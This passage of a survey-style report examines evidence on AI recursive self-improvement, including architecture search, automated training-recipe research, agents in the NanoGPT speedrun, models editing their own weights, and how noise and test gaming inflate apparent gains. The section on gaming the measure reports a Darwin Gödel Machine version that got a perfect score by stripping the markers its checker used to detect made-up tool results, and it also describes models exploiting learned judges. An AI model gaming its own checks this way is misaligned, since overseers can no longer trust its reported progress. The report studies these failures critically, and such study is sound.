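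Later methods cut the compute needed for a search to less than a day on one GPU, mainly by letting all the candidates share one set of weights. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared some of these methods with picking architectures at random from the same set of options. Random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, and other groups soon found that several more methods barely beat a random choice. People had designed the sets of options so well that almost every architecture in them was good, so a better search method could add little. The gains came largely from the design of these sets and from how researchers trained the final network.

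In 2021 another Google team got better results from an evolutionary search with more options, which could modify the transformer at the level of basic mathematical operations. The resulting network, Primer, matched an ordinary transformer of 1.9 billion weights on language tasks using a third of the training compute. One of its main changes was to square the output of a simple function inside each layer. The search program itself stayed the same, so finding a better network did not improve the next search.

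ASI-Arch, a 2025 system from a team in China, replaced the fixed menu with language models that propose ideas, write the code and analyse the results. The system searched for better versions of linear attention, a substitute that uses less compute for the step that links the parts of a transformer's input. In 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 GPU-hours, it found 106 architectures that its designers called state of the art. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, the paper on the system, reports that the number of such architectures rose in proportion to the compute used, and calls this the first scaling law for scientific discovery.

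Critics objected that the networks were very small, that they beat the baseline by margins too narrow to justify the title, and that nobody had shown the designs would help at the sizes laboratories use. The scaling law is also weak because the number of successes would rise in proportion to the number of experiments even if the search learned nothing and every experiment had the same 6% chance of beating a fixed baseline. A harder test would count only designs that beat all earlier ones, and 1,773 independent draws would produce about eight of those. The language models that ran the search did not use the new architectures, so ASI-Arch did not improve itself.

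### Training recipes

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent improve a training recipe. A training recipe includes the settings, the order of the training steps and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The agent edits the training script, which also defines the architecture, and trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. If the model's error on unseen text falls, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old script. The data and the test stay fixed. One GPU can run about 100 experiments overnight.

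Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried some 700 changes to a codebase he had already tuned by hand, and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger network to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, so the gains carried over to a somewhat larger scale. The five-minute limit fixes the time on a chip, not the number of operations, so an edit can score better just by keeping the chip busier. The limit also favours recipes that improve the model quickly at first over those that would do better in a longer run.

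*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes a version that also trains the agent on the outcomes of its experiments, which should make it a better researcher over time. That would be a recursive step, but the paper is too unreliable to count as evidence. It lists Claude, Anthropic's model, as a co-author from DeepMind, and reports adjusting the weights of a Claude model, although Anthropic has never released those weights. It gives the number of experiments in its overnight run as about 300 in the summary and 101 in the results. It also reports that stopping bad experiments early allowed 35% more experiments an hour, but its own formula and inputs give 52%.

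The NanoGPT speedrun is a better source because anyone can rerun its records. The data, the target error and the eight GPUs are fixed, and contestants may change almost anything else. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Ideas imported unchanged from papers or software libraries, including Primer's squared function, made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas contributed a further factor of 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6, for a total speed-up of 31 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

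AI agents shared credit for four records, each with a human partner. METR rated the originality of all four as shallow or moderate. In one, an agent called Station noticed that the compiled program was ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since many recent human records were no deeper. The teams did not disclose how much compute their agents used or how many attempts failed.

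A second study, in July, reported the missing costs. METR (2026) gave six models the record from March and a budget of up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, to improve on it. After careful retesting, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly half of the two best models' gains, and described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings.

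Human contestants needed much less compute than METR's agents. Two contestants who together set 25 records told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time, or about $280 per record. Six of their records together made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% gain cost roughly $170 in GPU time. In most of METR's runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, or about $5,000 or more for each 1% gain. METR attributes part of the difference to its own scaffold, which gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs and so encouraged wasteful experiments. The contestants' figure leaves out their labour, which was their main expense. One of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

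Agents did better in a narrower version of the contest, which fixes the architecture and counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result. The agents relied heavily on methods that people were publishing at the same time, and the company's staff stepped in about 100 times. When the staff allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent beat the baseline.

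Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger experiment, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each run used eight GPUs, and the agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The best models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped.

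This experiment gives some of the best evidence that a more capable model searches better with the same compute. After one day on eight GPUs, the best Fable 5 run had closed 41% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 had closed 8%. The comparison doesn't count the compute the models used to think, and Fable 5 may have seen more of the contest's published ideas in training. The experiment also doesn't show a system improving itself, because Fable 5's ability came from Anthropic's staff and data centres, not from anything it found in the speedrun.

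### Weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could improve its weights by reasoning about them instead of by training. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family their own weights, their marked answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a programming tool. A model could write code to change the weights and run the edited version up to 20 times, but the tool blocked all ordinary training. The architecture and number of weights stayed fixed.

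The largest model, with 27 billion weights, raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Its best edit added 0.5 to one type of setting in every linear-attention layer, which made the model less likely to run out of tokens before giving an answer. The unedited model often found the right result and then repeated itself until it reached the limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit therefore probably did more to help the model finish than to help it reason. Each session that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single GPU.

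The smaller models could not do this. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, then failed every problem in its own tests, and withdrew the changes only at the end. The 9-billion model did much the same but submitted its edit anyway, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The comparison covers only four sizes of one model family, with one or two sessions each, which is weak evidence for a general rule. But the results show that access to its own weights doesn't help a model unless it can also test a change and act on the result.

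In another test, the researchers replaced eight rows of one weight table with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model found the faulty table and limited the extreme values in it and in 19 healthy tables. This restored the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Limiting the faulty table alone would have restored accuracy to 55%.

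Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy rose and never fell over eight sessions, but the process was not recursive, because every session began with the original weights and no edited model edited itself again. The model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions, and three unrelated edits would by chance come in order of increasing quality one time in six. Whether the edited model would be better at editing remains untested.

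### The results at constant compute

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Compute used by the search | Gain | Better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Low-level routines | Gemini's architecture and training method | Thousands of proposals, total unknown | Gemini's training time down 1% | Barely |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Weights | Two weeks, about $22,000 | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Probably |
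| ELITE | Scaffold | Weights | 80 million tokens, $8 | 60% to 85.6% on 60 tasks | Not shown |
| AIDE² | Scaffold | Weights, budget per task | Eight days, total unknown | Grade from 0.703 to 0.778 | Inconclusive |
| Architecture search of 2016 | Architecture | Menu of parts, search program | 800 GPUs for 28 days | Error down 0.09 points | No |
| ASI-Arch | Architecture | The models running the search | 20,000 GPU-hours | 106 designs slightly above a baseline | No |
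| Autoresearch | Training script | Data, test, five-minute limit | About two days | Training time down 11% | Not tested |
| AutoResearch-RL | Training script, agent's weights | Data, test, five-minute limit | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable evidence |
| METR's speedrun agents | Whole training program | Data, target, eight GPUs | Up to $10,000 per model | Training 1.5% faster at best | Not tested |
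| Fable 5 in the optimiser contest | Optimiser and settings | Architecture, data | About 1,700 GPU-hours | 17% fewer steps | Not tested |
| Self-Rewriting | Weights | Architecture, number of weights | A few hours on one GPU per session | 57.2% to 63.8% | Not tested |

If constant compute means the same number of operations per answer, Self-Rewriting is the clearest success, because the edited model has no more weights than before and fewer of its answers reach the limit. AIDE² comes close, since its agents had the same dollar budget for each task before and after the rewrites, but dollars measure operations only roughly. The scores for ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine are harder to interpret because they count solved tasks without adjusting for the tokens each version used, so part of the gain may come from agents working longer on each problem.

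The speedrun and autoresearch are the relevant tests when the compute for training the successor is fixed. Agents working alone improved well-tuned recipes by between 1% and 11%, whereas people, with occasional help from agents, made the speedrun's training 31 times faster over two years. Fable 5's 17% is not quite comparable because the optimiser contest sets no time limit, so a method that does more work in each step can win without saving any compute.

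In the strictest sense of constant compute, where the same chips must also run the search, scaffolds give by far the best return on compute. Processing ELITE's 80 million tokens with a network of 100 billion weights would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or four seconds on the laboratory's chips. The 2.9 billion tokens of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rerun would take less than three minutes, not counting the time to run the agents' code.

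A better training recipe is worth the compute used to find it only if it works at a much larger scale. Prime Intellect's first search used 14,000 GPU-hours to save 2% of the steps in a training run of about 1.4 GPU-hours, so it would take half a million such runs to recover the compute. If the same 2% saving carried over to the laboratory's 17-day run, it would save about 80,000 chip-hours, nearly six times what the search used. Muon did carry over from the speedrun to large commercial models, but it was invented by people. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that its agents' methods would also carry over, and testing this would take far more compute than the search did.

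## Telling a real improvement from an apparent one

A self-improving system can improve only as well as it chooses which of its changes to keep. Suppose the laboratory's AI proposes 1,000 designs and keeps the one with the highest test score. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the chosen design's true quality will on average be only half as many standard deviations above the mean as its score is. If the correlation is zero, the choice is no better than a random one, however good the best of the 1,000 is.

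### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improvement research, order the signals that a system can learn from by how reliable they are:

1. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept a false result.
2. Execution feedback comes from running something, such as a compiler, a set of tests or a benchmark. It is reliable but incomplete, because a faulty program can pass every test.
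3. Learned judges are models that grade work. They agree with people about 80% of the time, but tend to favour long answers and their own writing.
4. Intrinsic signals include a model's confidence in its answer and the agreement between its repeated attempts. They are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come from systems near the top of this list. AlphaEvolve, for example, uses the top two levels, while systems that write whole research papers produce fluent claims that are hard to check. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It may arise partly because, without a reliable signal, nobody can show that a system improved, even if it did.

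One experiment in the survey tested the bottom level directly. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside information. The change per round fell by 55%, and by the end the models were mostly rewording their answers. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

The top level is limited too, because any checker that never accepts a false improvement must miss some real ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for sufficiently expressive programs, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same limit.

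### A thousand useless changes

Most practical systems rely on tests, whose scores vary by chance. Suppose the AI tries 1,000 changes to its scaffold, none of which has any effect, and runs each version once on 1,000 tasks. If every version has a 50% chance of solving each task, the scores vary around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 standard errors above the average, or about 55%. A single version would do that well by luck only about once in 1,700 tries, so the result looks convincing to anyone who sees only the best score.

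A system that accepts every change that beats its best score so far will accept about 6.5 of 1,000 useless changes, because even random scores sometimes set new records. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the system's log then shows steady progress, while a fresh test of the final version shows an average gain of zero. Luck is a poor explanation of Karpathy's result, because his agent found about three times as many improvements as luck would produce in 700 tries, and a larger network also trained faster in a separate test.

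Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores when small language models rewrite their own instructions. They checked the results on 600 questions not used to choose the rewrites. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of proposals were better than the instructions they would replace. When the system used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

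### What retesting costs

Retesting only the highest-scoring change takes little compute and usually exposes a false gain. Finding the changes that do help takes far more. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 trials a year and accepts at most a 5% chance of adopting any useless change. Suppose also that one change in 100 helps, by one standard error of a single trial. Even if the laboratory knows the starting score exactly, it must measure each change 16 times to recognise 80% of the good ones. It can then test 62 changes a year instead of 1,000, and it finds a real improvement about once every two years.

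Testing in stages works better. The laboratory can test 500 changes once each, then measure the best 50 ten more times each. This also takes 1,000 trials and finds about one real improvement a year, but misses the other four among the 500. If the good changes help by only half a standard error, each needs about four times as many measurements.

Reusing the same test creates a further problem, because each result shapes later proposals, which gradually adapt to the quirks of that test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, describe a method called REUSE that tells the proposing model only whether the system accepted a change. It also demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about

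√(2dL / n),

where n is the number of test tasks, d is the share of tasks on which the old and new versions get different results, and L grows with the number of rounds and accepted changes. With 2,000 tasks, eight proposals a round, d at 10% and a 5% overall chance of error, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is 6.0 points. Detecting 2.7 points at that stage would take about 10,000 tasks.

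Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a model that adjusted a program for classifying forest land. Under existing schemes, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements, while REUSE accepted none. But REUSE improved the final program's accuracy by 7.02 points, about the same as the 7.04 points gained by simply accepting the best-scoring proposal. Hu and Tang also found that stricter rules did not beat simple acceptance over whole runs. In these experiments, noise distorted the record of progress much more than it slowed progress. This is reassuring only where most mistakes are small and later changes can make up for them.

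### The RSI Tax

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, compared the compute agents use to improve themselves with the compute they use to do their work. The "tax" is the number of tokens used for improvement as a percentage of those used for the tasks. They gave agents two series of tasks, one of 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and one of 89 command-line tasks, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They ran each series with two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, for four settings in all. The weights stayed frozen, and the agents could change only their notes, skills or scaffold.

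| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | Tax in the four settings | Share of tax spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | None | None |
| ReasoningBank | Stored memories | 53.6% | 5–7% | None |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold | 57.1% | 109–329% | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Library of skills | 55.4% | 144–393% | 78.1% |
| RRSI | Scaffold | 54.9% | 126–347% | 93.6% |
| Simple notes | One short note | 59.2% | Under 0.4% | None |

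Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks in all four settings. Most of these improvement tokens went to rerunning the agent on old tasks to check whether a change had helped. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks. Every learning method except the simple notes used between 24% and 64% of its improvement tokens on changes that no later task used.

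The simple baseline does no testing. After every four tasks, the model reads records of its recent failures and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it has in context during later tasks. The baseline matched or beat the accuracy of the three token-heavy methods in every setting, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. ELITE, which also skipped the usual tests on coding tasks, had a similar advantage over the two older systems.

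Each method ran only once on each series, and with around 100 tasks the standard error of an accuracy is about five points. The notes' lead in any one setting could therefore be luck, but the difference in token use is far too large to be. The methods that used more tokens might still save tokens overall if they ran for longer. With DeepSeek on the command-line tasks, Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens on the tasks than the simple notes did, but 578 million on improvement. If it had then stopped updating and kept saving tokens at the same rate, its savings would have matched the tokens used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks, which is few for a large commercial service.

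### From small networks to large ones

With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory has to test most ideas on small networks, and a gain there may vanish in a large one. Published improvements often fail even when the size of the network changes little. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) retested more than 40 modifications of the transformer under the same conditions, in networks of about 220 million weights, and found that most did not help. The paper suggested that the original gains may have depended on details of a particular program or task.

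In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did the same for 19 other modifications, most of them newer, at 1.2 billion weights. Six scored clearly above the normal variation between runs and six clearly below it. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, only two of the gains remained, and one of those two designs failed to train at 3 billion weights. The gain from Primer's squared function was one of the four that the correction ruled out. However, the researchers used the same training settings throughout, which disadvantages any design that needs different ones.

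They also found that a model can get much worse with little change in prediction error, the usual measure in low-compute experiments. One modification raised the error by only 2.4% but cut accuracy on a set of 12 benchmarks by 16 points.

The measured gains from new optimisers depend heavily on tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers with AdamW, the standard one. The best, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in networks of 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many published twofold gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, and changing one setting could make AdamW itself up to twice as fast. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues instead that the new optimisers keep their advantage if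 engineers adjust their settings properly for each network size.

Small experiments can be informative, but only if researchers run many of them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 4 to 34 million weights and tried to predict the error of a network with 268 million. They saw no regular pattern with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but predicted the error accurately with 256. Running that many is feasible because the smallest networks train in under an hour on one GPU. However, the laboratory's 100-billion-weight network is almost 400 times larger than the largest they tested.

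Short training runs predict the results of longer ones imperfectly, even when model size is fixed. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), rankings after five minutes of training correlated at only 0.54 with rankings after longer training. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 designs this way should expect to keep only a little over half of its apparent lead.

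### Gaming the measure

A search can also exploit flaws in a test that raise the score every time, and retesting will not expose them. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which developers trained models against a learned judge, and the models' true quality rose at first, then fell. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a model that trained on problems it set itself and graded its own answers. It accepted more and more of these answers, while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

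Using a different judge for the final test may not help, because judges can share a bias. In one case, judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers as the original judge. Suppose a system's score rises by ten points, four of them only because the judge prefers longer answers. A second judge with half as strong a preference for length will still overstate the gain by two points. Measuring the shared bias requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judges' errors, such as a set of problems with known answers.

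A system that can change its own test may raise its score without improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers once asked it to stop a model from making up results for tools the model had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect made-up results. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that current systems work because people keep the test outside the code that the agent can edit. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes this separation part of its definition of an improvement procedure.

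However, new versions of a system eventually solve nearly all the tasks in a fixed test. The test then can't show which version is better, and somebody has to write a harder one. If the system writes the new test itself, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and rising scores may only mean that the test became easier. Developers can limit this problem by checking each new test against a fixed set of known answers. Schmid thinks full recursion requires a system that can make its own test harder without learning to cheat it, and knows of no public system that can.

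Judging which research is worth doing may be harder still. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals on which all twelve leading models tested overestimated how sound the proposals were.

### Targets that are cheap to check

Supporters of rapid self-improvement can reply that many valuable targets don't need such judgment. Timing a program shows whether it runs faster, and measuring a network's error on unseen text shows whether it predicts better. Even if an AI improved only things like these, the same chips could do many times as much work.

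Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, gave agents nine targets of this kind, including training time, memory use and the number of weights. A design counted only if its prediction error stayed below a fixed limit. The best agents, using Claude Opus 5 and up to 100 ten-minute experiments per target, cut training time from 600 seconds to 210 and the number of weights from 50 million to 13 million. A simple method that tried one change at a time came second overall, ahead of several more elaborate methods.

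The gains partly depended on the length of the test. When the team retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, all six ended up behind the original. In at least two, learning had slowed in less than half an hour because their training schedules suited short runs. But an agent that could select and adapt the ideas behind the programs, with an hour of training for each experiment, produced a network that beat the original with equal compute. Short tests can therefore find useful ideas even when the exact programs lose their advantage in longer runs.

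Skill at finding further improvements takes much more compute to check, because each measurement requires a whole search. A fair test gives the old and new versions the same starting design and the same compute. Otherwise, the new version may gain more only because it starts from a design that is easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only four of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver had run this test. Only 22% of the 90 had checked the results of two or more complete reruns, and the share was 14% in a sample that people coded more carefully. If a search occupies all the laboratory's chips for a year, running it three times with each of two versions would take six years.

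## How much past progress came from better software

Language models have improved for well over a decade, a much longer record than any single experiment provides. But companies also trained each generation with more compute, so measuring what better software contributed requires separating its effect from that of the added compute.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers first work out how much a model's capability rises when its developer uses more training compute but the same software. They can then subtract that effect from the difference in capability between an old model and a new one, and attribute the rest to software.

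Suppose this method shows that efficiency triples each year, and the laboratory with 10,000 chips repeats its standard run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations every year. After one year, the run produces a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations with the original software. After two years, it produces one that would have taken 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times as many as the run uses.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They then assumed that

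capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b is the quality of the software and k is how much extra compute helps. To find k, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the four models in each family with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

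The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. With fixed training compute, software would still have added about 0.3 points, slightly more than half, although the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. The other 0.25 points correspond to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, close to the 4.3-fold growth that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010.

### Why the estimates differ

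*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave an older estimate, of slower progress. It fitted a statistical model to the prediction errors of hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI presented this alongside later estimates, including those published in 2025 by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and by Aaron Scher, and added its own best guess.

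| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of prediction error | 3× | 1.5–64×, with later data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Capability scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Capability scale | 9× | 3–40× |
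| Scher | Compute needed to reach fixed capability levels | 16× (his own guess: 20×) | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, covering all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |

Much of the uncertainty comes from k. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the capability scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Without better software, a developer would need about 500 times as much compute to close that gap if k is average, about 190 times as much with the k of the Llama 2 family (0.20), and about 6,300 times as much with that of Llama 3.1 (0.12). The estimated software gain also ranges from 4× to 20× a year, depending on which k is used.

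Scher's method avoids k by tracking how much compute developers need to reach a chosen capability level. However, only a handful of models are near any one level, so a single odd pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. xAI probably used far more compute than it needed, since a fivefold software gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

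The 2024 statistical model has a different weakness. It treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

The estimates also cover different parts of training. The 2024 one covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later, in post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Teaching models to reason at length during post-training improved their results on some mathematics and science tests about as much as using ten times the compute would have. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend, so Epoch AI's figure of ten includes an educated guess about post-training.

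Companies may count some gains twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, suggests how such a figure could be too high. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because a larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then tune the programs to get back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold software gain, but overall only the number of chips has changed. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not have had this loss to recover.

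### Designs whose benefit grows with scale

If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Epoch AI finds it hard to explain such a large gain by better algorithms, because the two models don't look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual design changes. They trained small transformers with and without modern features and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. The features were:

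- the activation function, a simple function inside each layer;
- the positional encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range;
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the weights;
- the optimiser.

Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the common schedules performed almost equally well. The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage at small scale, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage.

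The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. It was 29-fold at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, and the team estimated 77-fold at 2017 compute levels by extending the curves. The Chinchilla law of 2022 also mattered more in larger runs. It corrected a rule that a team led by Jared Kaplan had published in 2020 for dividing extra compute between a larger network and more training text. The earlier rule gave too little to the text.

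| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The 2.6 includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. That leaves about 1.3 for everything else. The factor of two comes from other studies, and it too may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts kept growing as compute increased. The estimates were sevenfold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰.

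The total comes to 2.1 times a year. The older statistical estimate is 2.8 times a year, which implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Part of the difference could come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of the total.

Their result also depends on a very long extrapolation. Their largest network had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²², so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the estimate of 352 considerably. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and LSTMs might have scaled better with the same effort.

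With designs like these, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year without changing the design. Its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but there is no progress when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the model is always twice as efficient as the transformer.

### What happens if training compute stops growing

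A deliberately extreme model shows what this could mean for a laboratory that can't get more chips. Let T be training compute, A the scale up to which known designs keep becoming more efficient, and C effective compute, all in units of the same small starting run. Then

C = min(A, T) × T.

The first factor is algorithmic efficiency. It is limited either by the designs or by the compute available to exploit them, whichever is smaller.

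Suppose T is 100 and A is 1,000, so that C is 10,000. If the company triples its training compute, efficiency also triples, and C rises ninefold to 90,000. The usual method would count one of those triplings as software progress, although nobody improved the software. If T stays at 100, C stays at 10,000 even if an AI invents designs that raise A from 1,000 to a million. Better designs would raise C only if A started below T. If A started at 50, for example, they could at most double C.

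Real designs are less extreme, since some help at any scale. Forethought compared the two cases using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which had a higher total. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months (a 3.3-fold gain per year) with compute growing as it did, but would have doubled about every 13 months (a 1.9-fold gain per year) with training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the slower progress came from the switch to the transformer, so without an invention of that size the rate would have been far lower.

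Past research may be a poor guide to progress at fixed compute, because researchers expected to have several times more training compute every year and so had reason to pursue designs whose benefits would grow with it. If they had expected no more chips, they would have looked harder for designs that work best at the scale they already had. Epoch AI thinks such designs are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. This is weaker evidence if few people were looking, but companies can hardly have ignored the possibility, because a design that halved the compute needed for the next run would always have been useful.

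Forethought adds that each increase in compute makes it worth trying designs whose benefits were previously too small to notice. When compute stops growing, researchers will have had little time to explore the designs that work at the newest scale. The number of such designs is hard to predict from the history of smaller networks.

The size of the correction also depends on how often companies measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 software would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. It then trains the 2026 design with only 10²⁵ operations and finds that the old software would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result.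 The gain at constant training compute is a smaller but still substantial 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, which would keep the correction small, and asks them to publish the figures needed to check.

### How much of the progress is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that most of the gains credited to algorithms came from better training data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate more with other models, and pay experts to write examples for the tasks they care about. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, which they probably wouldn't do if data made little difference.

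Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by combining model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ran from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to a far larger collection filtered by a trained program. Patel and Han trained networks using up to 10¹⁹ operations and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better data was equivalent to 12 times as much compute, and better recipes to 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

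These gains came without an increase in training compute, so they are evidence against the extreme model in which progress stops. They may be smaller in large networks, because a large network can learn from almost anything, while a small one has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models, much of which made it possible to train large networks at all.

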